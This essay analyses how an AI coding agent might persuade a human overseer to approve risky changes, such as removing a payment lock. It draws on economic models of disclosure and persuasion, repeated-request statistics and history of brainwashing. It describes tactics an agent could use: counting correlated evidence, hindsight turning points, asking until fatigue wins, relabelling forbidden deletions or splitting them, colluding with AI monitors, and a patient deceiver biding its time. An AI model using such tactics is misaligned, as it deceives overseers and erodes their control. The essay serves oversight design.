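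People may also count one piece of evidence several times. The agent could quote five programmers who all say the lock is unnecessary, when four of them were repeating the fifth. If the engineer thinks each opinion doubles the odds that the lock is unnecessary, her belief goes from 10% to 78%, but if she counts them as one opinion it reaches only 18%. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a persuader with an unlimited number of signals can lead a listener who ignores how those signals are related to any belief. Real people have limited time and some suspicion, so the theorem describes an extreme case. It still shows that the limit on how far a persuader can move a listener depends on how carefully the listener checks whether the evidence is independent.

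A more capable persuader would probably be better at selecting evidence. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) proves that choosing which facts to report so that a listener's belief rises above some level is an NP-complete problem. This means that a proposed selection is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Twenty facts allow more than a million selections, and one fact can change what another seems to mean. A system with more computing power can search through more selections than a human advocate can.

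People accept arguments they would never have thought of, perhaps partly because such arguments are hard to find but easy to follow.

### What silence should mean

A careful listener can learn from what a persuader leaves out. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, on a scale from 1 to 5, and can prove it or stay silent but can't lie. Sellers with a 5 will prove it. Buyers will then take silence to mean 4 or less, so sellers with a 4 will prove theirs to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. If it works, buyers can assume that a silent seller's product is a 1.

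Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with 324 people in their main sessions, each of whom played 45 rounds. In each round, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most players with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet earned them more because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers.

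Some players who used silence strategically when they held the number were still fooled by it when they had to guess. Learning the true number after every round eventually brought behaviour into line with the theory. Telling players the overall disclosure rates late in the session, without this immediate feedback, was not enough. An engineer seldom gets such quick feedback, because a change she wrongly approved may not fail until months later, on the busiest day of the year.

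She could still treat a missing result as a failure. If she asks what happens when two retries overlap and the agent answers with something else, she should assume the test went badly. This works best when the agent could easily have produced the evidence. If a test needs equipment the agent doesn't have, even an honest agent won't have a result to show her.

### Supplying the interpretation

A persuader may be able to succeed without hiding anything, by offering a new interpretation of facts that everyone already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor considers every chance of success from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the entrepreneur's chance of success has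 stayed the same, the record implies a 57% chance that the sixth company will succeed.

The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. The forecast is now 80%. The story is assumed to be false, but it fits the record better than the true one. The chance of two failures followed by three successes is 8.3% under the entrepreneur's story and 1.7% under the true one. An investor who accepts whichever explanation makes the record more likely will therefore choose the false one.

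The test is unfair because the entrepreneur placed the turning point after seeing the results. The turning point could have come at any of four places in the record, and the average fit across all four is 3.8%. Correcting for this lowers the odds in favour of some change over none from five to one to about two to one. The investors in this model don't make that correction. Researchers often struggle with it too, and as Schwartzstein and Sunderam note, experimental economists have only fairly recently begun to register their hypotheses before seeing the data.

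A coding agent could tell the same kind of story about the payment service. If two months with double charges were followed by three without any, it could claim that last spring's database upgrade fixed the problem and made the lock unnecessary. The engineer might check every date and find them all correct. A longer record wouldn't necessarily protect her, because it would give the agent more places to put a turning point.

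This kind of persuasion also has a limit, because an explanation that would change people's minds a lot often fits the facts badly, and one that makes the facts look completely ordinary gives people little reason to change their minds. For example, a persuader can't use one successful free throw to prove that a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players often make free throws. False explanations can mislead people most when results are noisy or the truth itself is surprising.

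Different people also find different stories convincing. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader can sometimes win over two listeners with separate private messages when no public message would persuade both. A company could therefore require its agent to give every reviewer the same written case. Reviewers could then also notice if the agent had told one of them that the upgrade fixed the fault and another that the fault never existed.

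### When a second persuader helps

The debate experiments gave some reason to hope that an opposing adviser can expose what the first one left out. Theory supports this under certain conditions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a sophisticated decision-maker, who knows what the parties want and which facts matter, may learn everything she needs from one of them by being sceptical when that party withholds information. Competition between the parties doesn't generally protect a less sophisticated decision-maker, but it can help her if their interests are opposed strongly enough that one will want to reveal whatever the other hides.

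This benefit can disappear when presenting evidence takes time or other resources. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) analyses advisers who each have their own evidence and can hide it but can't falsify it. Suppose an agent has a mildly favourable test result that would take a lot of computing time to document. If it stays silent, the engineer will think worse of its case than the result deserves. But if a second agent is also reporting, the first expects that agent's evidence to correct part of the engineer's error. The first agent then has less to gain from documenting its own result, and may not do it. The engineer can end up worse off with two agents than with one, even if the agents want opposite things.

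The effect reverses when an agent takes a risk by hiding evidence, for example because an auditor may find it later and impose a penalty. The second agent is then likely to correct any false impression that the first agent's silence creates, so the first has less reason to risk the penalty. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. A company that uses rival AI advisers should therefore make it easy to submit evidence and risky to hide it. For AI systems, the penalty might be further training or the loss of permission to act.

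All of this assumes that advisers can't lie. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari ran an experiment in which two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests could misreport what they knew, at a cost to themselves. Decisions were no better than with a single adviser. Debaters who quote from a text are closer to the models of verifiable evidence, which may be one reason debate did better.

Competition between persuaders who offer rival interpretations has a different weakness. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that these persuaders tend to offer interpretations that fit the facts very closely, which leave listeners' beliefs close to what they were before. This would protect an engineer whose first opinion was right, but she might learn nothing from the logs.

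The two advisers also have to be real opponents. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda notes that AI systems may collude more easily than people because they could show each other parts of their code or reasoning. It also raises the unsettled question of what would make two models independent enough to monitor each other.

### Asking again

Even a careful listener makes mistakes when she is tired or in a hurry, and an agent that keeps asking is more likely to ask at such a moment. Suppose each request independently has a 2% chance of being wrongly approved. The chance that at least one of 50 requests is wrongly approved is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An agent that asked once an hour would make 50 requests in just over six working days.

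The attempts probably aren't independent, which greatly affects the chance of at least one wrongful approval. The table gives that chance under four assumptions, all starting with a 2% chance on the first attempt.

| What happens after the first attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The chance stays at 2% | 18% | 64% |
| It falls by a tenth each time, as she grows wary | 12% | 18% |
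| It rises by a twentieth each time, as she tires | 22% | 99% |
| 2% of engineers give way at once and the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Asch's subjects barely changed as the majority kept repeating wrong answers, and quiz takers became more resistant to an AI's lies. But false memories grew more common from one interview to the next, and people testing a coding agent refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. None of these experiments had a skilled persuader return for weeks about a single request, so we can't say which row is closest.

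If a perfect reasoner starts at 10% confidence and approves only at 90%, the chance that she ever approves is at most 11%, however often the agent returns. The growth in the table comes entirely from fatigue, inattention and errors such as counting an old argument as new evidence. A log of the arguments already considered would help with such errors.

Limiting the number of attempts is probably easier than making people nearly perfect. To keep the total risk below 5% over 50 independent attempts, the engineer would have to give way in no more than about one in 1,000 attempts. If the company allowed only two attempts, a 2% error rate would meet the same limit. The agent could earn another attempt by producing a new result that someone else can check. It could then get a wrong refusal corrected without repeating the request until the answer changes.

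### Rules that don't depend on the argument

A company could also take some decisions out of the conversation. It might forbid anyone to delete customer records without a backup, or to change the locking code until a test with two overlapping retries has passed. If software enforces the rule, the agent's 2% chance of persuading the engineer drops to zero for that action, and asking again doesn't help.

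The blogger Scott Alexander defends a more personal version of such a rule in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. The cycle ended when he read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so he decided to trust the professors and ignore any further arguments, even those he couldn't answer.

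By Bayes's rule, if false arguments convince an overseer as often as true ones do, her being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. If true arguments convince her 80% of the time and false ones 40%, being convinced should double the odds that the argument is true. She can find out which case applies to her only by testing herself on arguments whose correctness someone else knows. In the conspiracy experiments, very large changes of mind were about twice as common when AI argued against the theory as when it argued for it, so being strongly convinced may be weak evidence that an argument is true.

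The rule does harm when the argument is right. Suppose the engineer receives 100 requests that she can't assess, and 90 of them are sound. If she refuses them all, she blocks 90 good changes to stop 10 bad ones. This is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. Deleting the only copy of customer records easily meets that test, but changing the wording of an error message doesn't, so a single rule for all arguments she can't assess would be much too crude.

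Alexander is aware of the drawback. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he thinks only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that a belief everyone shares is wrong. But the engineer can refuse to act on an argument without forgetting it. She can leave the lock in place tonight and send the argument to a colleague who has a week to examine it.

Rules are also only as strong as their enforcement. Nearly all American prisoners in Korea told their interrogators more than the rule allowed, but they had to uphold it alone, while hungry and afraid. The engineer is under much less pressure, but a rule she can waive with a click still depends on her judgment at ten at night.

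A clever agent might look for ways around a rule without breaking it. It could describe a deletion as a "migration", or split one forbidden change into ten permitted ones. It could also argue with whoever writes the rules, perhaps by showing how many good changes the rules have blocked. Rules are safest when a program can check whether they apply and nobody can change them during a dispute.

AISI's agenda also raises the possibility of restricting the form of the agent's messages. The company could require the agent to report every test result in a fixed table, with no covering letter. This would make it harder for the agent to tell a misleading story, but it would also stop an honest agent from warning about a danger the table has no column for. It is still unclear how well such limits would work against an AI that is trying to deceive people.

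### How far to extrapolate

People who doubt that AI will ever be extremely persuasive can point to how rarely brainwashing has worked. Captors with total control over their prisoners won few converts, and most guests at the Unification Church's workshops left without joining. If isolation, hunger and months of effort do so little, clever text on a screen may not do much more. This is a strong argument against a persuader who can make anyone believe anything, but a weaker one against a persuader who needs one overseer to approve one request, because prisoners often complied without being converted. The captors also argued poorly, so their failure doesn't show what excellent arguments could have done.

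In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues on evolutionary grounds that people are not naturally gullible. Listeners who believed everything would have been exploited, and communication would have broken down. People therefore evolved to compare what they hear with what they already believe, and to consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. In his view, people too tired or distracted to think tend to reject unfamiliar ideas.

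The people who opposed the AI's position but still moved towards it show that this vigilance is far from complete. It also evolved to deal with other humans, who need time to invent details and have reputations to lose. An AI system can produce a detailed case for almost anything in seconds, and the usual signs of competence, such as fluency and wide knowledge, are weak evidence that it is honest. Falling back on the familiar doesn't help much with routine approvals either, because after a hundred requests the familiar response is to click "approve".

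Evolution might also have left little room for improvement. People have been trying to persuade one another for as long as they have had language, so the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of what is possible. AI's lead over champion debaters shows that humans had not quite reached that limit, though much of the lead came from speed and length. Persuasiveness has risen only slowly with model size, and if the trend in the British experiments continued, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add only about 5 points.

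People who expect AI to become more persuasive point to how much practice it gets. A chatbot that talks to a million people a day holds as many conversations every 15 minutes as a professional canvasser typically holds in a career, which gives it more feedback on what works than any human has had. The British experiments got only modest gains from such feedback, but they used single conversations about politics. A company that trains an agent on months of approvals might get a different result.

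The case for tailoring messages to each listener is still mostly theoretical. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, private messages help the persuader because listeners differ in what they already believe. Experimenters have given AI few personal details about its listeners, and those details made it only slightly more persuasive.

A small advantage may also be enough. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 requests to decide, her confidence in them is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and she approves everything above 50. An agent that raises her confidence in each by 5 points gets another 50 requests approved. If it can choose which requests to focus on, it will pick those just below 50.

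A persuader might not need unusual skill at persuasion if it has been right often enough. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that her agent is waiting for a valuable opportunity to mislead her. An honest agent and a patient deceiver would both give her good advice 200 times in a row, so after 200 good answers she should still put the chance at 1%, although she will probably feel much safer. The agent's record is good evidence of its competence but poor evidence of what it will do when it would gain from lying.

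Sceptics can reply that all these advantages require access to the person being persuaded, and that a company decides whom its agent may contact, how often and at what length. This seems right to me as a matter of engineering, but it makes safety depend on companies restricting access when they have reasons to allow more. An agent that can read a user's messages and contact the user's colleagues directly is more useful than one that can communicate only through a form.

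### Captors, groups and AI systems compared

Much of the disagreement is over which historical persuader an AI system most resembles. The table compares an AI system that argues with its overseer to Korean War captors and groups such as the Unification Church.

| Feature | Captors | High-control group | AI system and overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Hunger, threats, sometimes manacles | Usually none | None |
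| Control of information | Nearly complete | Strong at workshops, weaker outside | Whatever she reads through it |
| Control of companions | Separated friends and planted informers | Gave guests a constant companion | None, unless it also directs her other advisers |
| Knowledge of the person | Poor in the camps, good in the Peking cells | Grew with friendship | Potentially every exchange they have had |
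| Command of the subject | Knew doctrine but misjudged the audience | Knew doctrine | Often better than hers |
| Stamina | Months, in shifts | Limited by members' time | Practically unlimited |
| Number of people at once | One camp or cell | About one guest per companion | Thousands |
| Cost of refusing | Punishment or smaller rations | Friends, and for members often home and work | Delay and perhaps an annoyed manager |
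| What counts as success | Propaganda or a sincere confession | Years of commitment | One approval |

The captors and groups had more power over people's lives than the AI system has, which helped them with the hard task of changing someone's allegiance. The AI system has the much easier task of getting the engineer to approve a change. Its advantages in stamina and numbers also matter most when a single lapse is enough. The history of brainwashing is therefore a better guide to whether the engineer will come to share her agent's aims than to whether she will approve its change.

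Some of the entries in the last column could become more like the captors' entries without anyone intending it. If the engineer lets the agent summarise her email, it controls part of her mail. If the company replaces her colleagues with AI reviewers that the agent directs, it controls her companions too. And if her manager starts counting refused requests against her, she will have more to lose by refusing.
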